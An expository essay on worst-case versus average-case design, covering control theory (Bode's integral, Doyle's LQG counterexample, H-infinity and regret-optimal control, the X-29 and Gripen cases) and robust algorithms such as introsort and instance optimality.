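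Suppose a controller cuts disturbances tenfold up to 1 rad/s. That band contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30 to the integral of ln|S|. If all the amplification must fit between 1 and 10 rad/s, ln|S| must average 2.30/9 = 0.256 there, so the geometric average of |S| is about 1.29. If the plant also has an unstable pole at 3 rad/s, the integral must equal 3π = 9.42. The upper band must then contribute 11.73, which raises the geometric average of |S| to about 3.7, and L comes within 0.27 of −1 somewhere in that band. The pole causes most of this amplification, since the average would still be 2.85 if the controller left disturbances below 1 rad/s unchanged.

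No choice of controller changes this, because it follows from the relation between S and L. In the half of the complex plane that represents growing signals, ln|S| is a harmonic function, like the steady temperature in a metal plate, so its values along the edge, the line of ordinary frequencies, must balance. The fast roll-off sets the balance at zero, and each unstable pole shifts it by π times its real part, because L is infinite there and S is zero. The controller affects the integral only through L and any unstable poles of its own. The same equation therefore applies to learned and hand-tuned controllers, as long as the loop is linear and time-invariant (its response is proportional to its input and doesn't change over time). Neural network controllers are nonlinear, but a smooth one is nearly linear for small deviations around a steady state, and the integral applies there.

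Spreading the amplification thinly over a wide range of frequencies fails, although |S| in the stable example would average only 1.002 if the amplification could extend to 1,000 rad/s. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell (not the statistician Charles Stein), explains why in *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture. The loop would have to follow a precise response over the whole range, but every piece of hardware has what he calls an available bandwidth, beyond which nobody knows its response accurately. He suggests calling the integrated log sensitivity "dirt", because a designer can dig it out of one frequency band only by piling it up in another.

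### An optimal regulator with generous margins

In the 1960s control theorists began to derive controllers by optimisation. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) applies when the plant's equations are linear and the controller can measure its whole state. The state is the list of quantities, such as position and velocity, that describe everything about the present relevant to the future. LQR minimises a quadratic penalty on the state plus another on control effort, and the resulting control input is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. If white noise disturbs the plant, the same rule gives the lowest long-run average penalty.

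This average-case optimum also has a strong worst-case guarantee. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace it to an inequality of Rudolf Kalman's, which for a single control input is |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency. The course notes *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* explain that L therefore never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1, which covers the real axis between −2 and 0. A real value of L at −2 or beyond must shrink by at least half to reach −1, and no value lies between −1 and 0 for a higher gain to move onto −1, so the loop stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor above 1/2. A value of size 1 that is at least 1 away from −1 must differ from it in angle by at least 60°, so the phase margin is at least 60°. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the result to several control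 inputs and to some nonlinear and time-varying errors.

Kalman's inequality also means that |S| never exceeds 1, even for an unstable plant. This doesn't contradict Bode's integral, because the LQR loop gain falls off only as 1/ω, too slowly for the formula to apply. Avoiding amplification this way requires an accurate response at arbitrarily high frequencies, which real hardware doesn't have.

### Doyle's counterexample

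Few controllers can measure the whole state, so the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller estimates it with a Kalman filter. The filter runs a copy of the model and continually corrects it by a multiple of the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. The designer can calculate the filter and the regulator separately. Under Gaussian noise, the combination has the lowest average cost of any controller. *LQG Robustness* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, calls the controller's guaranteed closed-loop stability "great news", but the guarantee assumes the model is right.

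The remaining question was what margins LQG guarantees when the model is slightly wrong. The entire abstract of John Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) is "There are none." His proof is a plant with two state variables, one control u and one sensor reading y:

- x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ + w.
- x₂ changes at the rate x₂ + u + w.
- y = x₁ + v.

In matrix form, A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0; 1] and C = [1 0], with semicolons separating rows. The white noises w and v have intensities σ and 1, and the cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Without control, the plant is unstable, with a double pole at 1 rad/s.

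1. The optimal regulator applies u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q).
2. The optimal filter adds d(y − x̂₁) to the rate of change of both estimates, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).
3. Suppose the actuator is slightly stronger or weaker than the model says, so that the plant receives mu while the filter's copy of the model still uses u.
4. Plant and filter together have four state variables, and the loop is stable only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive.
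5. The constant coefficient is 1 + (1 − m)df, so the loop becomes unstable once m reaches 1 + 1/(df).
6. The linear coefficient is d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df, which also puts a limit on how far m can fall below 1.

Both d and f are above 4, so a gain 6.25% too high makes the system unstable for every choice of q and σ. As q and σ grow, both limits approach m = 1. When both states are measured exactly, the same regulator is stable for every m above 2/f, which is always less than 1/2. The table gives the full stable range, computed with the Routh–Hurwitz test for the polynomial.

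| q and σ | Gain error tolerated by LQR | Gain error tolerated by LQG |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −53% to unlimited | −7.9% to +5.6% |
| 100 | −84% to unlimited | −6.2% to +0.67% |
| 10,000 | −98% to unlimited | −0.95% to +0.01% |

At q = σ = 1, the phase margin is about 62° for LQR and 9° for LQG. LQG's margin is smaller because the modelled noise always pushes x₁ and x₂ equally, so the filter always corrects both estimates by the same amount, but a gain error pushes only x₂. The larger σ is, the more strongly the filter applies this mismatched correction.

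Engineers at the time often raised σ or lowered the penalty on control effort, hoping to make a design less sensitive. In this example both changes make it more fragile. Doyle adds that stable plants can also have arbitrarily small margins. The example shows that optimality alone does not guarantee a margin, so a designer has to check each controller separately. It doesn't show how common fragile designs are, and many LQG controllers have good margins.

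### Loop transfer recovery

Doyle ended his note by suggesting that making the filter deliberately suboptimal, by adding fictitious noise to its model, might fix this. He and Gunter Stein developed the idea into a method called loop transfer recovery. The designer pretends that strong noise enters the plant through the control input, where the gain error acts. The stronger this fictitious noise, the faster the filter responds to measurements, and the closer the LQG loop comes to the LQR loop and its margins. The method can fail for plants that first move the wrong way in response to a control, as some aircraft do.

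This raises the average cost under the real noise. The table shows by how much for Doyle's plant with q = 1, but with the real noise entering only x₂, with intensity 1. The stability test is the same as before, and the average costs follow from the standard equations for the filter's error.

| Noise intensity assumed by the filter | Gain error tolerated | Average cost relative to optimum |
|---:|---:|---:|
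| 1 (the true value) | −9% to +8% | 1 |
| 4 | −11% to +12% | 1.05 |
| 100 | −23% to +35% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | −40% to +146% | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | −48% to +505% | 560 |

The first step away from the optimum worsens average performance only slightly, as expected from the flatness argument. Recovering nearly all of the LQR margin worsens it severely here, because a filter that responds very quickly also passes sensor noise to the actuator. A designer would stop well before the last row. The fictitious noise also has to enter in the right place. If it enters both variables, as in Doyle's original example, making it stronger lowers the largest gain the loop can tolerate. Loop transfer recovery adjusts the trade-off indirectly, through a false noise model, whereas later H-infinity and mixed designs include robustness in the optimisation itself.

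### Unstable aircraft

Designers sometimes make aircraft unstable on purpose. A stable aeroplane needs a tail that pushes down against the lift of the wings, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was meant to be only slightly unstable around and above the speed of sound. But lift acts further forward on a wing at lower speeds, which gave the aircraft an unstable pole of up to 6 rad/s. Without correction, a deviation in pitch would double in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying it by hand to balancing a one-foot stick.

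Fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate limited the available bandwidth to about 40 rad/s. The designers wanted |S| to be small at low frequencies, rising in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s. If |S| then stays flat up to 40 rad/s, Bode's integral gives a flat level of e^((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.7 (Stein gives 1.75). For a stable aircraft with the same target, the level would be only 1.08.

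Military specifications required a phase margin of 45°, and a controller of this shape could reach at most 35°. Several design teams used modern optimisation methods to look for an acceptable controller, without success. According to Stein, they realised only late in the project that the physics ruled it out. The X-29 flew under a special exemption, with engineers checking its margins in flight, and made 374 test flights without an accident before it retired in 1992. Gera and Bosworth's *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests* (1987) describes how the engineers calculated the loop's frequency response on the ground from data the aircraft transmitted. Stein found that the flight results closely matched the curve he had derived from Bode's integral. His rule of thumb for later designs is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. For the X-29 the ratio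 was less than seven.

All these margins hold only if the control surfaces move as commanded. But the surfaces have a maximum speed, so a controller can stabilize an unstable aircraft only for disturbances and commands below a certain size. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, the aircraft followed one command but diverged when the command was slightly larger.

The Swedish JAS 39 Gripen, about half as unstable as the X-29, showed this danger in flight. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 after oscillations in which its control surfaces reached their limits. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a production aircraft crashed during a display over central Stockholm in August 1993. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them fairly minor.

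*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission, describes the second crash. As the pilot rolled out of a slow turn, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and began to lag behind his commands. His corrections then came too late and made the oscillation worse. Within about 2.5 seconds the pitching had grown too large for the control system to contain, and the aircraft stalled too low to recover. FV-nytt's *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994) reports a parliamentary commission's conclusion that different faults in the control system had contributed to the two crashes.

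The developers had found that a pilot could push the aircraft out of control in this way. They accepted the risk because they judged that pilots wouldn't fly like that. Statens haverikommission considered the judgement reasonable, but said that Saab should have done a deeper analysis, given what it already knew about the limits on surface speed. The board also compared real landings with simulated ones in similar turbulence. All three test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator, one of them by more than 80%.

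## Control since 1981: worst-case design and the compromise with average cost

Doyle's example showed that a controller with the lowest average cost may have almost no safety margin. George Zames of McGill University proposed a different objective in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981). The designer gives each frequency a weight and looks for the controller that minimizes the peak of the weighted |S|, instead of averaging over frequencies. Bode's integral still makes some amplification unavoidable, but the designer can use the weights to choose the frequencies where it occurs.

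In a linear system, the peak amplification across all frequencies describes a worst case, because its square equals the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, where energy is the sum of squares over time. Engineers call this peak the H-infinity gain, after a family of function spaces named for the mathematician G. H. Hardy. They call the average cost under white noise, which LQR and LQG minimise, the H2 cost.

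A limit on the gain also protects against errors in the model. Suppose the model leaves out some effect that turns the system's output into an extra disturbance. If the loop's gain is at most γ and the missing effect has a gain below 1/γ, a signal that travels round both comes back weaker than it started, so it can't sustain an oscillation. Zames had published this small-gain theorem in 1966. The guarantee covers only errors below this limit, so the designer still has to know how large the errors can be.

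### A game against the disturbance

A system with one state variable shows how the design works. Let x be the deviation from a target. At each step the controller observes x and applies a correction u, then a disturbance w arrives, and the next deviation is x + u + w. Each step costs x² + u².

The squared gain is at most γ² if the total cost never exceeds γ² times the energy of the disturbance. To test this, imagine an opponent who chooses w, collects the cost as income and pays γ² for each unit of energy. If the opponent can't make a profit starting from x = 0, the guarantee holds. The calculation runs backwards in time:

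1. Suppose the opponent's best profit from a deviation x onwards is Px², for some number P.
2. Once the controller has chosen u, the opponent chooses w to maximise P(x + u + w)² − γ²w². If P is γ² or more, the profit can be unlimited. Otherwise the maximum is M(x + u)², where M = Pγ²/(γ² − P).
3. The controller minimises u² + M(x + u)². The answer is u = −kx with k = M/(1 + M).
4. Adding the x² of the current step gives P = 1 + M/(1 + M), which together with step 2 determines P.

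For γ² = 3, this gives k = 0.82. If γ² is very large, the penalty on disturbances leaves the opponent using almost none, and k falls to 0.618, the LQR value. As γ² falls towards 2, k rises to 1. Below 2 there is no solution, so no controller can guarantee a squared gain below 2.

With several state variables, P and M become matrices, and steps 2 to 4 combine into a Riccati equation, the type of quadratic matrix equation also used in LQR. If the controller can't measure the whole state, a second Riccati equation gives a filter. In *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (1989), Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis proved that a controller with gain below γ exists exactly when both equations have suitable solutions and together they satisfy a third condition. A designer can approach the smallest attainable gain by testing a value of γ, raising or lowering it according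 to the result, and repeating. The controller needs no more state variables than the plant model, as with LQG.

### The frontier for one state variable

With u = −kx, the next deviation is (1 − k)x + w. If w is white noise with variance 1, the variance of x settles at 1/(2k − k²), so the average cost is (1 + k²)/(2k − k²). For k between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance is a long, steady push. A push of size 1 holds x at 1/k and u at −1, so the squared worst-case gain is 1 + 1/k².

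| k | Average cost | Squared worst-case gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.707 | 1.64 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Increasing k from 0.618 to 0.8 raises the average cost by 6% and reduces the squared worst-case gain by 29%. Increasing k from 0.8 to 1 raises the average cost by another 17% and reduces the squared worst-case gain by only 22%. The average cost rises less in the first step, as expected from the flatness argument.

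At k = 1 the two figures are equal. That controller fully cancels each disturbance one step after it arrives, so its cost is 2 per unit of disturbance energy, whatever the pattern. The average-case design has a cost of 3.62 per unit against a steady push, but only 0.72 against a disturbance that changes sign at every step. Choosing k = 1 therefore reduces the cost of the hardest disturbance but gives up the lower cost on easy ones.

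### Capping the gain

Mixed H2/H-infinity design minimises the average cost among controllers whose gain stays below a cap β, instead of minimising the gain itself. In the one-variable system, a cap of 3 on the squared gain gives k = 0.707 and an average cost only 1.4% above the optimum.

With more variables, this problem has no known exact solution in general. If the controller with the lowest average cost meets the cap, it solves the problem. Otherwise, the designer can minimise an upper bound on the average cost, as Bernstein and Haddad (1989) do in *LQG Control with an H∞ Performance Bound*. The true average cost depends on the covariance matrix of the state, which solves a linear equation. Bernstein and Haddad add a quadratic term, proportional to 1/β², to this equation. The new equation has a suitable solution only if the gain is below β, and that solution is never smaller than the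 true covariance. Finding this one matrix therefore shows that the controller meets the cap and gives an upper bound on its average cost.

Minimizing the upper bound gives an overly conservative controller. In the one-variable system with a cap of 3 on the squared gain, the bound is lowest at k = 0.82, which is also the game's controller for γ² = 3. This controller's squared gain is 2.48, well below the cap, and its average cost is 7% above the optimum instead of 1.4%.

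What can be solved, when the controller measures the whole state, depends on the version of the problem:

| What the designer minimises under the cap | Solution |
|---|---|
| True average cost | No general exact method |
| Upper bound, same weights for cost and gain | One Riccati equation |
| Upper bound, different weights | Convex optimisation |

The last row comes from Khargonekar and Rotea's *Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (1991). Bernstein and Haddad had shown that an optimal controller for that case must satisfy a set of linked Riccati equations, but the equations were hard to solve, and they had not shown that satisfying them was enough to make a controller optimal. Khargonekar and Rotea changed the variables to make the problem convex, so a computer could get as close to the optimum as the user wanted.

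Convex methods slow down as systems grow, and they need a model. Many researchers would rather adjust the controller's gain matrix K directly, step by step, as in reinforcement learning. Such a search can stop at a point that is only locally best. The set of matrices that meet the cap isn't convex, and Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H∞ Control*, give an example in which two matrices meet it and their average does not. But they also prove that wherever the gradient of the upper bound is zero inside the permitted set, the controller is globally optimal. Their proof pairs every permitted K with a point of a convex problem similar to Khargonekar and Rotea's, so that a stationary point of one problem must be an optimum of the other.

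The theorem concerns the upper bound, so a global optimum may still be more cautious than the cap requires. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an optimum exists or that a particular algorithm will reach it. When the weights for cost and gain differ and the cap is tight, the best value may lie on the edge of the permitted set, where the gain equals the cap. Pai and colleagues tested a fast iterative method on a problem with three state variables and different weights. It converged at a cap of 18, cycled at 14 and left the permitted set at 6. On a larger problem with a 90-by-90 gain matrix and a loose cap, the iterative method took 0.6 seconds and the convex solver took 90 seconds.

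The convex solver worked for all three caps in the small test, and its results trace part of a frontier. The smallest attainable gain in this system is about 5.24.

| Cap on the gain | Gain reached | Average cost relative to optimum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 19.15 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 15.2 | 1.01 |
| 14 | 13.1 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 5.96 | 1.98 |

Cutting the gain by about a third raises the average cost by 3%, while bringing the gain close to its smallest attainable value doubles the average cost. The gap between the first two columns again shows how conservative the upper bound is. With the gain capped at 18, a program that searched for the lowest true average cost found a controller with a gain of 17.9 and an average cost indistinguishable from the optimum. It found no usable controller at the two tighter caps.

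### What makes robustness expensive

Full protection raises the average cost by 24% in the one-variable system and by roughly 100% or more in the three-variable example. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied which properties of a system determine the size of this increase. In their set-up, borrowed from adversarial training in machine learning, the disturbance has a random part and a part chosen by an opponent who sees the random part and has a fixed budget of average power. The best controller is the one from the H-infinity game, at a level γ that depends on the amount of noise and decreases as the opponent's budget grows.

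When the opponent is absent, this controller then has a higher average cost than LQR. Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the difference, and for a given system with a large enough γ, both shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴. In the one-variable system, the extra cost falls from 0.0070 at γ² = 10 to 0.0016 at γ² = 20, a little over a factor of four, which is consistent with that rate. At γ² = 10, the squared gain is already 10% lower than LQR's, while the average cost is 0.4% higher.

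The upper bound grows when the system is hard to control, that is, when moving the state in some direction takes a lot of control energy. In the one-variable system, suppose each correction has only half its intended effect, so the next deviation is x + u/2 + w. The controller with the smallest worst-case gain then has an average cost 95% above the optimum, compared with 24% before. The lower bound grows when disturbances can push the state a long way even under LQR control. No choice of weights removes this cost, because it comes from the plant.

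The formulas contain large constants and high powers, so they are more useful for ranking systems than for predicting how much average performance any one system loses to robustness. The bounds apply when the designer fixes γ. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, only conjecture that the same properties matter in the same way when the designer fixes the opponent's budget instead.

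Their simulations support the conjecture. In one, the control acts on a velocity, which changes a position through a coupling varied from 0.3 to 1.2. The weaker the coupling, the more the robust controller lost in average cost. The 2022 paper also compares four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747. The average-case controller did best under pure random noise, with the new controller close behind. The new controller did best against the opponent, as expected, because it was designed for that opponent. It also did best when the noise had a slowly drifting mean, a disturbance it was not designed for.

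When the controller has to estimate the state from noisy sensors, observability, or how clearly each state variable shows up in the measurements, also matters. The 2023 paper proves similar bounds for estimation alone, with observability in place of controllability. In its simulations of estimation and control together, poor controllability and poor observability made each other's effects worse. The theory for this combined problem is less complete. The best controller is no longer the standard H-infinity one, and Lee and colleagues compute it with an alternating procedure that works in practice but has not been proved to converge.

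### Regret against a controller that knows the future

H-infinity design judges a controller by its cost against the worst disturbance, even if no controller could have done much better. Around 2021, Oron Sabag, Gautam Goel, Babak Hassibi and colleagues developed regret-optimal control as an alternative. Regret here is the difference between the controller's cost and that of a clairvoyant controller, which knows the whole disturbance in advance and minimises the cost for it. (In online learning, the comparison is usually with the best fixed choice.) The regret-optimal controller has the smallest possible worst-case regret per unit of disturbance energy.

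In the one-variable system, the clairvoyant applies the LQR correction, −0.618x, and also subtracts 0.618 times a weighted sum of the disturbances still to come. The current one has weight 1, the next 0.382, the one after that 0.146, and so on. An ordinary controller's regret is 2.618 times the sum of the squared differences between its corrections and those the clairvoyant would make from the same position. The ordinary controller can't see future disturbances, but it can work out the last one from how x changed. The regret-optimal rule turns out to be

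u = −0.618x − 0.276 × (the last disturbance).

The extra term helps when disturbances are steady, because the last one resembles the next, but does harm when they alternate in sign. The coefficient 0.276 balances these effects so that the regret is 1.37 per unit of energy at every frequency, and no ordinary controller has a lower worst-case regret.

| Controller | Average cost | Squared worst-case gain | Worst-case regret |
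|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average-case optimum (k = 0.618) | 1.62 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| Fixed k = 0.854 | 1.77 | 2.37 | 1.49 |
| Regret-optimal | 1.82 | 2.37 | 1.37 |
| Worst-case optimum (k = 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0 |

The regret-optimal controller lies between the average-case and worst-case designs on both average cost and worst-case gain, but it isn't on the frontier between them. The fixed rule with k = 0.854 has the same worst-case gain and a 3% lower average cost, so a designer who cares only about those two measures would do better with a mixed design.

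Regret adds a guarantee for each disturbance separately. When the clairvoyant's cost is low, the regret-optimal controller's cost can't be far above it, so regret gives a kind of favourable-case guarantee without specifying the favourable condition in advance. Of the two controllers with equal worst-case gain, the regret-optimal one costs 2.00 per unit of energy against a disturbance that cycles every eight steps, and the fixed rule costs 2.12. But when the disturbance's sign alternates at every step, the fixed rule costs 1.32 and the regret-optimal controller 1.57, so a smaller worst-case regret doesn't mean less regret for every disturbance.

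### Stock control with the wrong demand forecast

*Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (Polatov and Sabag, 2026) extends the idea to systems with finitely many states, which needn't be linear. Its benchmark is a controller that is given only the next n disturbances and is designed for the worst case after those. The actual controller can reproduce the benchmark's decisions n steps late, because by then it has observed all the information they were based on. It has to track its own state, the benchmark's state n steps ago and the last n disturbances. In a stock-control example with 40 stock levels and 24 levels of demand, that gives 38,400 combinations for n = 1 and 921,600 for n = 2.

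In one test, average demand switches at random between a low rate and a rate 3 units higher, typically staying at each for about ten periods. The average-case policies assume a constant average demand of 2 or 5. The table gives the discounted cost of each policy.

| Policy | Low rate 4 | Low rate 8 | Low rate 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst-case | 57.5 | 51.4 | 72.2 |
| Average-case, assumes 2 | 29.8 | 65.2 | 133.7 |
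| Average-case, assumes 5 | 19.0 | 45.2 | 113.0 |
| Regret-optimal, n = 1 | 44.3 | 41.9 | 78.9 |
| Regret-optimal, n = 2 | 39.9 | 38.5 | 82.0 |

At the middle demand rate, both regret-optimal policies have lower costs than all the other policies, and the one with n = 2 costs 15% less than the best of the others. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that minimizing regret combines the advantages of worst-case and average-case design. At the other two rates, the regret-optimal policies' costs fall between those of the other policies. The policy with n = 2 costs more than twice as much as the average-case policy that assumes a rate of 5 when demand is low, and 14% more than the worst-case policy when demand is high.

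Even at the middle rate, the average-case policies that regret beats have a badly wrong forecast, since true demand there averages 9.5. Polatov and Sabag's table has no policy designed for that rate. Their results do make a good case for regret when the forecast could be wrong in either direction. If the three demand rates are equally likely, the policy with n = 2 has the lowest mean cost, 53.5, against 59.1 for the better average-case policy and 60.4 for the worst-case one.

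### When the noise distribution is uncertain

Designers often have some data on the disturbance, but too little to trust an estimated distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against the worst expected cost, works for controllers too. Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, replace expected cost with expected regret, and allow any distribution whose mean and covariance lie within chosen distances of the estimates. They reduce the problem to minimising a sum of three terms:

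- the expected regret under the estimated covariance;
- the worst-case regret per unit of disturbance energy, multiplied by the allowed error in the mean;
- a measure of how sensitive the regret is to the covariance, multiplied by the allowed error in it.

With no allowance for error in the estimated distribution, the result is the ordinary average-case controller for that distribution. A very large allowance for error in the mean gives the regret-optimal controller. A large allowance for error in the covariance gives LQR if the error is measured in a particular way, because the penalty then amounts to the expected regret under white noise. The designer can therefore move continuously between these designs. Al Taha and Bitar acknowledge that the worst expected cost may be higher than if the designer had minimised it directly.

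They tested this on a two-variable system over ten periods, with only 23 recorded disturbance sequences to learn from, and repeated the test 200 times. When the disturbances were independent over time, the version that leads to LQR matched the best controller that knew the true distribution, partly because LQR is optimal for such disturbances. The controller that minimised worst expected cost did best only in a narrow band of strong positive correlations between successive disturbances. Outside that band, the regret-based controllers were substantially better. Each method used the allowance that worked best under the true distribution, which a designer wouldn't know. In practice, the designer would have to choose the allowance by testing on held-out data, which would probably lose some of the benefit.

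### Seeing the disturbance coming

Some machines can measure part of the disturbance before it arrives. Wind turbines can carry laser sensors that measure the approaching wind, and a car's suspension can use a scan of the road ahead. Liu and Seiler (2026) prove in *Regret of H∞ Preview Controllers* that as the preview gets longer, the smallest worst-case gain and the smallest worst-case regret both approach the clairvoyant's values. The clairvoyant's correction gives geometrically shrinking weights to later disturbances, so a controller that uses the same formula but stops at the end of a long preview loses very little. The best controller with that preview does at least as well.

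The convergence is fast in the one-variable system. Each disturbance available to the controller before it acts divides the smallest worst-case regret by 6.9, from 1.37 with none to 0.20 with the current disturbance and 0.03 with the current and next. With both available, a single controller has an average cost of 0.48 and a squared worst-case gain of at most 1.03, compared with 0.45 and 1.00 for the clairvoyant controller. The designer therefore no longer has to choose between low average cost and low worst-case gain, provided the sensor is accurate.

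## Algorithms since 1997: fallbacks, and predictions that may be wrong

A program that sorts a list, unlike an aircraft, can abandon a bad attempt and start again, losing only time. When mistakes waste only time, one design can often have good worst-case, average-case and favourable-case guarantees at once. These guarantees conflict again when each choice is final.

### Sorting with a fallback

Quicksort picks one item of a list as the pivot, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger items on the other, and then sorts each side the same way. If the pivots land near the middle, a list of n items needs about log₂ n rounds of splitting, and each round passes over n items, so the time grows as n log n. If the pivots keep landing near one end, each split removes only a few items and the time grows as n². Heapsort's time never grows faster than n log n, but it usually takes two to five times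 as long as quicksort.

Programmers reduce the danger by using the median of the first, middle and last items as the pivot. David Musser, in *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms* (1997), constructed lists that defeat this precaution. With 100,000 items, each of the first 25,000 splits removes only two items, so these splits alone scan about 1.9 billion items, counting repeats. Sorting the whole list with balanced splits would scan about 1.7 million.

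Musser's solution, introsort, starts as quicksort and counts how many splits led to each piece of the list. When the count for a piece reaches twice log₂ n (32 for 100,000 items), introsort sorts that piece with heapsort instead. Each item therefore goes through at most that many splits, so the splitting takes at most order n log n time. The pieces left to heapsort don't overlap, so sorting them all takes no longer than the bound for running heapsort on the whole list, which is also order n log n.

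On random lists, introsort performs almost exactly the same operations as quicksort, because the splits rarely go deep enough to trigger heapsort. On a bad list of 100,000 items, it took less than 1/200 of quicksort's time. Using heapsort from the start would have been slightly faster on that list, since the 32 splits before the switch achieve almost nothing. Musser also describes "two-faced" lists, which produce bad splits up to the limit and are random after that. Introsort switches to heapsort just when quicksort would have recovered, but it loses far less time on these lists than it saves on the bad ones.

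The usual average for quicksort assumes that every order of the list is equally likely. Musser points out that some researchers prefer a distribution that gives more weight to lists a short program can generate. A short program can generate his bad lists, and under such a distribution quicksort's average time is also of order n². Introsort's worst case is of order n log n, so its average stays at that order under any distribution.

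*Hybrid Sorting Algorithms*, a chapter of a Kansas State University textbook, ranks the best versions of introsort among the best sorting methods available, except for nearly sorted lists. Timsort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, handles those lists well. It looks for runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges them. A sorted list of n items is a single run, which Timsort confirms with only n − 1 comparisons. With many short runs, merging takes at most about log₂ n rounds, so the worst case is still of order n log n. Timsort's main disadvantage is that merging can need temporary space for half the list.

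Data structures can combine guarantees in a similar way. A heap stores items and removes the smallest on request, which normally takes time of order log n for n items. In *Heaps and Their Working Sets* (2026), Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues construct a heap that takes order log s, where s is the number of stored items that are no older than the one removed. If the smallest item is always the newest, each removal takes constant time, and if it is the oldest, the time is still of order log n. These times are averages over a sequence of operations. Only insertion is slower, by an amount that grows so slowly with n that it hardly matters.

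### Running two methods side by side

A simple argument gives a similar result for almost any pair of methods. Suppose one takes *a* seconds on some input and the other takes *b*. If each has its own copy of the input and they take turns in short time slices until either finishes, the total time is at most about twice the smaller of *a* and *b*.

Because this bound holds for every input, it also holds for the worst, average and best cases. If one method has the better worst case and the other the better average, the combination takes at most twice the better time on each measure. The methods can also get unequal shares of the running time. If the first gets 90%, the combination takes at most about 11% longer than that method alone and at most ten times as long as the other. With k methods and equal shares, the combination takes at most k times as long as the fastest method.

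Introsort avoids even the factor-of-two slowdown on ordinary inputs because it monitors quicksort's progress. It switches to the fallback only after too many nested splits, and it keeps the splits already made. An algorithm whose progress can't be measured before it finishes can't use this shortcut, but it can still run alongside another.

The argument requires that the losing method's work can be discarded and that neither method does anything irreversible. Two sorting programs meet these conditions, but two trading programs that share an account don't, because the account can't both keep a share and sell it. For the same reason, a safe fallback controller for a machine has to take over before the damage is done. Even when actions are reversible, one method may leave the system in a state that is bad for the other, for example by filling a computer's cache with the wrong pages. *Learning-Augmented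 Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a theorem that combines algorithms to account for their state.

### Being the best on every input

On every input, running a few algorithms side by side takes at most a constant factor longer than running the fastest of them alone. Instance optimality extends this comparison to every correct algorithm. Van der Hoog, Rotenberg and Rutschmann (2025), in *Tight Better-Than-Worst-Case Bounds for Element Distinctness and Set Intersection*, give the usual definition: an algorithm is instance-optimal if there is a constant c such that, on every sufficiently large input, it takes at most c times as long as any other correct algorithm.

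This is often impossible. Thorup and Wang (2025) show why in *Instance-Optimality of Bidirectional PageRank Estimation*, using the problem of deciding whether any two of n entries are equal.

1. For any two positions i and j, there is a correct algorithm that compares those two entries first and searches the whole list only if they differ. If they happen to be equal, it finishes in constant time.
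2. An instance-optimal algorithm would have to match the luckiest of these on every list with a duplicate. It would therefore answer "yes" within some fixed number of steps, C.
3. Anyone could then run it for C steps and answer "no" if it hadn't found a duplicate, which would settle every list in C steps.
4. But a reliable "no" requires looking at a number of entries proportional to n, since an unread entry could match another. So no instance-optimal algorithm exists.

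Running all the lucky algorithms side by side doesn't help, because their number grows with the input. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs of positions, so the slowdown could be a factor of 499,500.

Instance optimality is possible when no competing algorithm can gain much from a lucky guess. Thorup and Wang study PageRank, which measures the importance of a web page by the chance that someone following random links ends up there. They prove that, on every network of n pages where only a few pages have links to or from nearly all the others, a simple algorithm takes at most a power of log n times as long as the fastest correct algorithm. Its running time ranges from order log n to order n, depending on the network. The guarantee fails when almost every page links to all the rest. A specialised algorithm can detect this by checking about log n pages and then return roughly 1/n as the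 PageRank of any page, while the general algorithm takes time of roughly order n.

Another approach is to compare algorithms on groups of similar inputs. Van der Hoog and colleagues group lists by their pattern of duplicates and judge each algorithm by its slowest time within a group, so an algorithm no longer benefits from guessing a particular pair of positions. If half the entries are identical, finding the median reveals a duplicate in time of order n, whereas a list without duplicates needs order n log n comparisons. A single deterministic algorithm can come within a factor of order log log n of the best algorithm for every group, and no deterministic algorithm can do better. For a million entries, log₂ log₂ n is only about 4.

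### Predictions in online problems

In an online problem, an algorithm must act before it has seen the whole input and can't undo its actions. Computer scientists traditionally judge such algorithms by the competitive ratio, the largest possible ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest cost attainable with hindsight. This worst-case measure ignores anything the designer may know about likely inputs. Since 2018, researchers have studied algorithms that also receive a prediction, usually from machine learning, with no guarantee that it is accurate.

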